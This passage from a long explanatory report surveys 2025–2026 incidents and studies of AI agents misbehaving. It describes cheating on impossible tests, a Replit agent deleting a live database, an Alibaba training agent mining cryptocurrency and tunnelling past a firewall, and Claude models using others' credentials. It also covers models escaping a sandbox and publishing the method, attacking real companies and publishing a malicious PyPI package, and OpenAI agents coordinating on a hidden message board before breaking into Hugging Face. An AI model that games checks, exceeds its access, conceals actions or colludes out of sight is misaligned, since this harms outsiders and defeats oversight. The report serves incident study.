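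The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems in *ImpossibleBench*. When the tests were contradictory, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. On the long tasks, strict wording reduced its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. The short-problem results seem to conflict with METR's, possibly because the prompts differed. METR mostly told the model what not to do, while the strictest *ImpossibleBench* prompt also included an instruction to stop and point out the faulty test. The models and tasks differed too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

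Cheating fell further when Zhong and colleagues let the models end a task by asking for human intervention. On the long tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The researchers also tried hiding the tests, which almost eliminated successful cheating but made the models worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and prevented one kind of cheating, but not the others.

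For OpenAI's models, then, much of the cheating seems to have depended on having no accepted way to give up. Agents on real networks can also face tasks that are impossible within their scope, because a password is missing or a server is broken. An agent that can hand such a task back to a person has an alternative to exceeding that scope.

These were programming puzzles in a sandbox, and the cheats harmed nobody. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) includes a case that shows what the same behaviour could do in an office. An agent based on o3 had to audit a fictional company's transactions and get the result past an automatic check so that the company could close its accounts for the quarter. When the check rejected the first audit for finding too few anomalies, the agent loosened the definition of a suspicious transaction. It also found and repaired a real bug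 in the audit program, but it left the looser definition in place and did not mention the change when questioned. Contributors to the bounty could refine their scenarios until an agent misbehaved, and only nine of the 295 submissions won a prize, so the case does not show how common this behaviour is.

### How learning to cheat can spread

Anthropic's *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (November 2025) found that cheating on programming tasks can lead to other kinds of misbehavior. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. According to Rogero, rates of deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research all rose drastically. When asked to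 help write a program for detecting cheating, the model tried to weaken it in 12% of runs.

Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested this model only by talking to it would have seen little wrong.

In a remedy called inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still learns to cheat, but it mostly doesn't develop the other misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that misbehaviour spreads because rewarding a model for breaking rules teaches it to be the kind of system that breaks rules, and permission prevents this because cheating no longer breaks a rule. Rogero cautions that researchers poorly understand why the method works and have found gaps in it.

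The experiment involved nobody outside the laboratory, and the researchers deliberately made cheating easy by supplying the methods and choosing tasks where those methods would work. It showed that the spread can happen in a realistic training process, but not how much of it happened in any model on sale.

### The deletion of a live database

By mid-2025, agents were damaging live systems. In July, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

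The agent's account had permission to write to the live database, so the only barrier was an instruction in ordinary language. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it gave explanations for its action, but a model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The agent may have misread the state of the database or given the instruction too little weight. The agent's own user bore the loss, and because the data was recovered, the people and companies in the records suffered no known harm.

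### The training run that set off a firewall

Replit's agent was a finished product with a customer, but *Let It Flow* (2025) describes trouble that began during an agent's training. This technical report covers ROME, an open-source model from teams at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The teams trained it to complete programming and other tasks by running commands in sandboxes. The software that managed the sandboxes restricted which outside addresses each one could reach.

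Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from servers that were training an AI agent. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by performing calculations. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

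In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, using a type of connection that can let outsiders past the firewall. It also mined cryptocurrency on some of the processors assigned to training. The tasks did not request or require either action. *Let It Flow* mentions higher operating costs and legal and reputational risks, all of which fell on Alibaba, and reports no harm to outsiders. But an unauthorised connection to an unknown machine could have put other people's data at risk.

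The report calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't explain how mining could have raised the agent's score. Omohundro's chess robot acquires resources because they help it play, whereas coins would not help an agent repair a program. The agent that collected more keys than it could use may be a closer comparison, if acquiring computing power or access had often come before success in training. The model might also have reproduced sequences of commands from the text it first learned from. The account of the incident doesn't give the number of episodes or quote the agent's reasoning, so it can't settle the question. It does establish that the developers hadn't anticipated the behaviour and that they learned of it from a firewall rather than from their training measurements.

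The team responded by adding safety hazards based on such temptations to otherwise ordinary tasks and training the model on solutions that avoided the hazards.

Rogero summarises a related problem at another Alibaba team, which develops the Qwen models. While training a programming agent, the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, the website where many programmers store their code, because the agent could use them to find existing solutions. The agent tried other commands to get around the block. The reason is much easier to identify in this case, because finding the solution would have earned the reward.

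### Using other people's credentials

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports a real case similar to the hypothetical office agent that logged in with a colleague's password. An Anthropic employee using an early version of the model for everyday work asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced token belonging to someone else, and used that instead of asking the employee to log in. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token was another user's.

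In a second case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer it was using. It then posted a question to an automated assistant in a public channel from its user's account. This case is less clear because the user had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that computer. Those permissions didn't obviously include posting in the user's name, but a reasonable assistant could have been unsure.

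Other incidents involved no credentials. The model changed a setting so it could use an internal feature for an unsupported purpose, even though the setting's name included a warning that anyone who did this would be fired. When it thought a process it had started was broken, it shut down all of its user's processes on that system. In another project, it destroyed a user's existing changes. All the reported damage stayed inside Anthropic.

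Anthropic also used an older Claude model to check about 10% of the model's actions in its staff's programming work. The check found occasional incidents of the same kinds but nothing worse. The card doesn't give a rate for the use of other people's credentials, so we can't tell whether this happened once in a thousand tasks or once in a million.

In Anthropic's controlled tests, Opus 4.6 behaved better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in some ways and worse in others. On impossible programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time without special instructions and 23% when told not to, compared with 55% and 35% for Opus 4.5. When operating programs on a screen, Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely to take flagrant shortcuts, such as grabbing credentials to get past a login page, but it more often worked around obstacles in other ways without asking, even when its instructions discouraged this.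 When a user asked it to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. In a real office, the recipient would have had good reason to believe that email.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Most employees who use a model for work want it to behave, but agents with their own email accounts also deal with strangers, who may not. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model memory, tools and messaging accounts. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Each agent had a human owner and its own virtual machine, where it could run any command its account allowed. The agents used email and the chat service Discord, and they could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them and tried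 to make them fail.

In the best-known case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it, Ash suggested resetting the whole email account, and she agreed. Ash erased its local email setup and reported success, but the message was still on the email provider's server. Ash could no longer use its email, and its owner had to reinstall it.

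In other cases, the agents did things for strangers that only the agents' owners should have been able to authorise. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number in its owner's email, but revealed the number when someone asked for the whole message. The owner's identity and personal details were invented for the test. An agent also accepted an impostor as its owner, although it had detected the same impersonation in a different channel.

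Harmless-looking requests could have lasting effects. When a researcher asked Ash to watch a file for changes, it started two programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. Ash and another agent, Flux, had instructions to respond to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). That is a small amount for nine days, but nobody had intended the exchange to use the owners' machines permanently.

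Ash also wrote about its first week of sending emails and posted the account on Discord and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It named six researchers in the post without asking them. When one of them objected, Ash offered to remove his name. He kept rejecting its offers and demanding more, until Ash had deleted names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other users. The episode ended when Ash's owner told it that it could stay. The post is the study's clearest case of an agent harming people who had not asked it for anything, though all six belonged to the laboratory running the experiment.

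Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures were possible, and did not estimate how often they occur. Many of the failures depended on a person pushing the agent towards them, which makes them closer to misuse than to the accidents in Anthropic's offices. The agents resisted some attempts, including a request to help fake an email's sender. They often got stuck during setup and usually waited for detailed instructions, even when told to act by themselves. Most of the harm came from agents doing what the last person asked without checking whether that person had the authority to ask.

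### Rarer failures with larger consequences

Better alignment does not necessarily make overstepping less of a problem, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned to date by a significant margin, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview harder work, wider access and less supervision because it was so reliable.

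In the most widely reported incident, a simulated user in a test told an earlier version of the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few approved services. The model gained broad access to the internet and emailed the researcher, as instructed. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public.

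The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI systems, lists only the posting as the incident. It leaves out the escape and the email because the user had requested both. The test had authorised the model to defeat one particular barrier, but not to publish instructions for doing so. The available evidence doesn't establish that anyone misused the posts. Anthropic notes that the model did not reach the company's internal systems or the files containing its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

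In another case, an employee asked for help preparing code-related material, and an earlier version of the model published it on a public GitHub page against the employee's intent. Both early and final versions also occasionally used seemingly harmless web services to show confidential information to Anthropic's staff, creating pages that outsiders could also access. There was no sign of malicious intent. The model needed a way to display the information, and the convenient tool made it public. Anthropic found such transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses in monitored internal use and added safeguards against them.

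Earlier versions also searched for credentials, and in several cases obtained ones that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including those for messaging and for storing code. They sometimes did this after the harness had explicitly warned them not to work around the obstacle. When a researcher asked for one unproductive evaluation to be stopped, the model shut down every similar evaluation that anyone at the company was running, despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases, earlier versions also tried to conceal actions that they appeared to recognise as forbidden. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions.

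Most of these behaviours were very rare. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of responses, usually when the model lacked the access its task required or when a fault had blocked its work. During training, the model tried to get past network restrictions and download something that would shorten its task in about 0.05% of episodes, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. Over a million episodes, even these low rates would produce about 500 attempts and 100 successes. Each success could also teach the model to do it again, unless the developers notice and withhold the reward.

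Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The evidence supports this. In every case Anthropic observed in training, the model used its unauthorised internet access only for the task. Even the model's public posts look like an excessive attempt to prove that it had succeeded.

A simple misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation. When Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during these actions, they regularly found patterns associated with breaking rules, security risks and concealment, even when none of these appeared in its written reasoning. These patterns are indirect evidence, since a model can represent the idea of a rule without weighing it as a person would. But they suggest that the model often had the relevant information and acted anyway, much as o3 had done when it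 planned to cheat. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Mythos 5, also reports occasional reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, along with internal signs that the model recognised them as violations.

Anthropic's safety tests did not predict the worst incidents. For the first time, the company had kept a new model out of its internal programming tools for 24 hours while specialists examined it. They found no coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, but the most serious behaviour appeared only once employees were using the model. Anthropic says this happened partly because rare behaviour shows up only in a very large number of runs, and partly because it had difficulty making its automated tests imitate long working sessions on networked computers. It also says it had seen milder forms of the same shortcuts in training but did not know how they would carry over to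 real work.

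## April to July 2026: Claude models enter three organisations' systems, taking them for a simulation

Between April and July 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations after receiving instructions that wrongly described their environment. In most of the incidents inside Anthropic, the model seemed to have enough information to see that it was exceeding its authority. In these break-ins, the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation clearly contributed to the harm, but later experiments cast doubt on how much it explains.

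Anthropic found the break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, that its own models had entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations and began searching the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. The earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its findings on July 30, and neither had detected the break-in.

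### A false statement and no boundaries

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The instructions also did not limit where the model could look for the flag. As usual in Anthropic's hacking evaluations, the safeguards against misuse were off, but these models had their safety training.

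The models used a connection that was already open, so they did not have to defeat a barrier, according to a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Some early coverage described this as an escape, including Nolan (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment.

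Under these instructions, a model can reach a harmful conclusion by valid reasoning. If the environment has no internet access, every machine the model can reach must be part of the exercise. The model can reach a company's server, so it concludes that the server is part of the exercise and that it is allowed to break in. The only error is the premise that the environment has no internet access. A realistic-looking server alone doesn't refute that premise, because people who build these exercises often add realistic details on purpose.

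Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" in such instructions instead of "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the old wording is false, but the new wording still tells the model not to use the connection.

A false starting belief should also weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model begins 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, which is odds of 99 to 1. It then finds three independent clues, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Each clue divides the odds by ten, so the odds fall to about 1 to 10, and the model should now be 91% sure that the systems are real. If each clue were only twice as likely on the real internet, the model would need seven of them before it should think the systems were more likely real than simulated.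 The models had time to collect far more than seven clues, because each run involved at least ten hours of active work and more than a thousand actions.

### Opus 4.7: a real company with the fictional company's name

Claude Opus 4.7's task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. A real company happened to have a website under almost the same name as the fictional one. In four runs, the model failed to get the user's name from its intended target, found the real company and attacked it. Across these runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of data from the company's live service. In July, Anthropic considered this incident's impact the most serious of the three.

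In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that describes the most aggressive of the four runs in detail. The model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it discovered the real company. It then downloaded all users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, and its chain of thought mentioned a "real website" and real users. But it wrongly assumed that the company was an authorised part of the exercise, because it could reach the website from the exercise network and the names matched.

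To find out how the model interpreted its situation, Anthropic's researchers stopped the record of the run at various points and inserted questions. The model answered "yes" 89% of the time when asked whether the target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. On average, it estimated a 25% chance that the company it was attacking had nothing to do with the exercise, although it might never have made such an estimate if nobody had asked.

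The researchers also edited the record and let the model continue from there, to see which information would change its behaviour. They counted how often it acted against the real company's site:

| Added to the record | Any action against the site | Actions beyond reading data or pages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
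| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, whereas evidence that the model lacked permission made a large one. This fits the explanation that Opus 4.7 acted because it falsely believed it was authorised. However, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of the replays. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's live system, it admitted every time that nobody had.

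### Mythos 5: a harmful package on a public registry

Claude Mythos 5 also had to break into a fictional company. In the exercise, it found setup instructions for the company's staff that included installing a Python package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public registry, and wait for the fictional company to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended a solution like this. If they did, they would have meant it to happen inside the simulation, but the model reached the real registry.

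To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried first required a phone number. It looked for money to pay for a phone number, including by trying credentials for online payment services and searching for cryptocurrency. It had committed to the plan at around action 70 of the run's 1,881, and it first published the package at around action 1,400.

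The package then ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The model had not targeted this company or known that it existed. The run timed out while the model was preparing another harmful package.

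PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) found in public registry records that the package appeared on July 18, went into quarantine within 18 minutes, and was downloaded 19 times that day through Python's standard installer. The model had set no limit on who could install the package, and the damage was limited mainly because PyPI reacted quickly and few people had any reason to install it.

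### How Mythos 5 argued itself back into a simulation

Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

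According to Anthropic's July report, the model took the systems for a simulation partly because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, though they were genuine. It also took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. A language model learns from text that ends at some date, so it can mistake a real later date for an invented one.

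After that, the model generally interpreted new evidence to fit its conclusion. When it found many real internet domains, it called them a "very elaborate" simulation. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

For the September assessment, Anthropic's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could read this evidence correctly. They showed separate copies of the model each result from the run without the history that led up to it. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. It had attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in 27%. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something in the run's history led it to a different conclusion.

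The history seems to have mattered most once the model had committed to the attack. When the researchers stopped the record shortly after the decision to publish and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero by the time the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout.

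### Whether the false belief caused the attack

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the target was simulated, then weakening that belief should have made it attack less. The researchers tested this in replays by adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs.

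When the researchers inserted a line stating plainly that the machine was a live host on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's false belief that it was in a simulation therefore mattered, because it mostly stopped when the researchers removed that belief completely. But it was also willing to continue while it thought the harm might be real.

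That willingness is a problem whatever the right estimate was. At one point in the record, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target belonged to real outsiders, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. Even 5% is a high chance of attacking an uninvolved company when the benefit is a solved exercise. Across many such conversations, when challenged, the model backed away from its admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its activity only 7% of the time.

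Another experiment suggests that the model continued partly because it had already started. The researchers added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the message.

It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 was being honest in its reasoning. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers told it that its answer was a private note, and 13% otherwise. The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning mentioned a simulation, the tool described the internal activity as a sign of a real system. The tool's output can include fabricated details, and Anthropic considers the result weak evidence. The researchers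 found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

All these replays start from a record in which the model had already done some of the work, so they may overstate how often it would behave this way from the start. Other models also judged most of the outcomes. The comparisons between edited and unedited records are more reliable than any single percentage.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had acted on a false belief and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It made an exception for Mythos 5, judging that the lengths to which the model went "fall short of ideal behavior" whatever it believed about its environment. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning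 and partly to recklessness, meaning that a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

### The research model: a lucky stop

The remaining incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. The model was working on its intended target when the testing system shut that target down, as it was set to do after 24 hours. The model went looking for the missing machine and ended up on the internet.

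Unlike Mythos 5, it investigated whether this internet was real, writing roughly 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The websites' security certificates were genuine, but some replies arrived faster than the model thought possible over a real connection. It decided it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its old target belonged to other competitors in the exercise. It tried to enter several of them and got into one, which belonged to a real company. There it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the system remotely.

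The research model recognised the name of a real company more than 400 actions after the attacks began, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, this looked like the most encouraging part of the affair, because the research model was the newest of the three and the only one to recognise a real target and stop without being told to. Anthropic warned at the time that the three cases were not a controlled comparison. The models had faced different exercises and different evidence, so the pattern might have had nothing to do with newer models being better.

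The warning was justified, because when Anthropic's researchers later replayed the record from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each further group of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance (1 − 0.945¹⁰) of stopping within 100 actions and about a 94% chance within 500. But if a model that has explained the evidence away once tends to do so again, the chances are not independent, and it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

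The research model also interpreted the evidence with a bias, though a smaller one than Mythos 5's. While deciding whether the internet was real, it classed 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system. A separate copy that saw the same items one at a time classed 66% that way. The research model repeated its wrong conclusion, that the internet was simulated, in 75% of replays.

In another replay, the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A permitted way out had similarly reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. When the researchers instead showed the model unambiguous evidence that the internet was real but didn't let it end the task, it never attacked the real systems, but it always started searching for other targets that might be simulated.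 A model that has to keep searching has more chances to mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

### Why "this is a simulation" comes easily

During training, a model that decides it is in a simulation is usually right. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use mock websites and applications, and the company suggests that its models may therefore assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

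In about one in 4,000 of its training episodes, Mythos 5 had acted recklessly, dishonestly or destructively and given the simulated setting as a reason. The behaviour was concentrated in a group of tasks on websites and computer programs, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible. In one case, the model had no payment card of its own and bought a ticket with a colleague's, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

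The CoinRun agent had learned to run right because the coin was always on the right. Something similar may have happened with these training tasks, where it was always true that the website was fake, that nobody would be hurt and that the task could go on. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave this excuse less often as training progressed, which would be surprising if training was steadily rewarding it. The company did not find a single root cause.

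### The fourth incident and the outside checks

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that the July search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it explored further, entered an outside party's machine and gained administrator access. There it collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information.

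This model never described its surroundings as simulated, but it assumed that the machines were part of the exercise. The possibility that they were not appears in only 1% of its reasoning passages. In its initial assessment, Anthropic rated the incident as less worrying than the others, largely because the model had tried to stop. The company then searched about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases of similar severity.

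Most public information about these incidents comes from Anthropic. It has released the record of the Mythos 5 run, which fills 1,022 pages according to Hakan, so outsiders can check at least that case. Irregular has said little. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes Irregular's call for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem", and a spokesperson told Axios that the company was still doing its own investigation.

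METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. Its agreement with Anthropic covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received employee-level access. No METR findings on the incidents appear to be public as of early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a different document and is based on that document alone.

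### From rare failures to expected incidents

Six harmful runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer that ran such a test a few hundred times would probably see nothing wrong. But developers run hacking evaluations many thousands of times. If each run has the same small probability p of causing an incident, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in n runs is

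1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a one in 23,500 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful run is about 35% over 10,000 runs and 99% over 100,000 runs. Over 100,000 runs, the developer should expect about four harmful ones.

However, the runs were not independent. Four of the six harmful runs used the same exercise, with the same coincidence of names, and attacked the same company. If we count incidents instead of harmful runs, there were three in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. The chance of at least one incident then falls to about 19% for 10,000 runs and 88% for 100,000. The expected number of harmful runs stays the same, but because they come in groups, a developer may see none for a long time and then several at once.

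The three incidents had a common cause: all took place in exercises from one partner in which someone had left a connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes a problem in the supply of evaluations, not a set of independent model failures. The runs may also have affected one another. While attacking the real company, Opus 4.7 found user accounts whose names referred to a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them. Such traces could make a real system look even more like part of an exercise.

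The overall rate therefore averages very different situations. In a properly sealed environment, the chance of harming an outsider this way is close to zero. It may be high where a connection is open, the flag is out of reach and the model cannot give up. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs were of this dangerous kind, the rate among them would be six in 1,000. Another 10,000 runs like them would then produce about 60 harmful runs, compared with fewer than one at the overall rate.

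The fourth incident brings the total to seven harmful runs. Dividing seven by 141,006 would not give a valid rate, because the extra run came from outside that group. Dividing by the 481 million records in the later search gives about one in 69 million, which is just as misleading because so many of those records involved no hacking exercise. To estimate the risk in its next evaluation, a developer would need to know how many runs combine an open connection with a task the model cannot complete, but Anthropic had not known about the open connection until it went looking.

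## May to July 2026: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face while taking a test

OpenAI's agents had no open internet connection and broke through the barriers around them, unlike the Claude models in Anthropic's tests, which used a connection that people had left open by mistake. OpenAI's agents also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the behaviour that led to the break-in began in May, in training tasks unrelated to hacking.

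### How a package service became a message board

OpenAI's research agents worked in separate sandboxes and installed extra software through OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from public registries and stores them for reuse. Many of the agents connected to the same copy with the same login.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a May 8 training task in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent attacked Artifactory to try to reach the files. The attack failed, but during it the agent wrote a file to the service. Agents had done this at least once before, on April 20.

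On May 12, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not get. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. The login OpenAI had given them for installing software also let them write files that other agents could read, so they didn't need to exploit any flaw.

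By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board, but the board stayed in use.

Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated run found credentials that six Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. The agents used these credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in, but its agents were using strangers' accounts on Hugging Face more than six weeks before it.

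On June 11, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to Artifactory and could read the messages that earlier agents had left. It later carried out most of the attack.

### ExploitGym

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real flaws. Of these tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system, and 185 involve V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

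In each task, the agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn these into an attack that gives it more control over a target machine than it should have, and prove it succeeded by retrieving a flag. To pass the published version of the test, the agent must also have used the assigned flaw rather than an easier way in, which a second model checks by reading the record of the run.

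*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not use this second check. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

The tasks are hard, and some are probably impossible. With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. OpenAI later found that no model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Wijk and colleagues cite the test makers' estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked through the assigned flaw. The two figures may be compatible, because an agent can sometimes get the right flag another way.

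An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating, as in *ImpossibleBench*. But the agents taking ExploitGym were skilled at hacking, had reduced safeguards and in many cases could keep working for several days.

### An alert, an outage and a restart

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory. This access let them change the service itself, and they used it to run their own commands there until July 4. One agent also created a permanent user account.

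The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. This looks like the clearest missed opportunity, because people at OpenAI knew all this two weeks before the break-in.

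Late on July 4, the agents' heavy activity made Artifactory unavailable. When OpenAI's responders investigated on July 5, they found the unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken over the service. They shut Artifactory down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6, they switched to a rebuilt copy that blocked the known flaw and held none of the old messages. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog.

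These repairs addressed the flaw and the shared login, but not the agents' tendency to use the service for other purposes. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

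### The break-in of July 11 to 13

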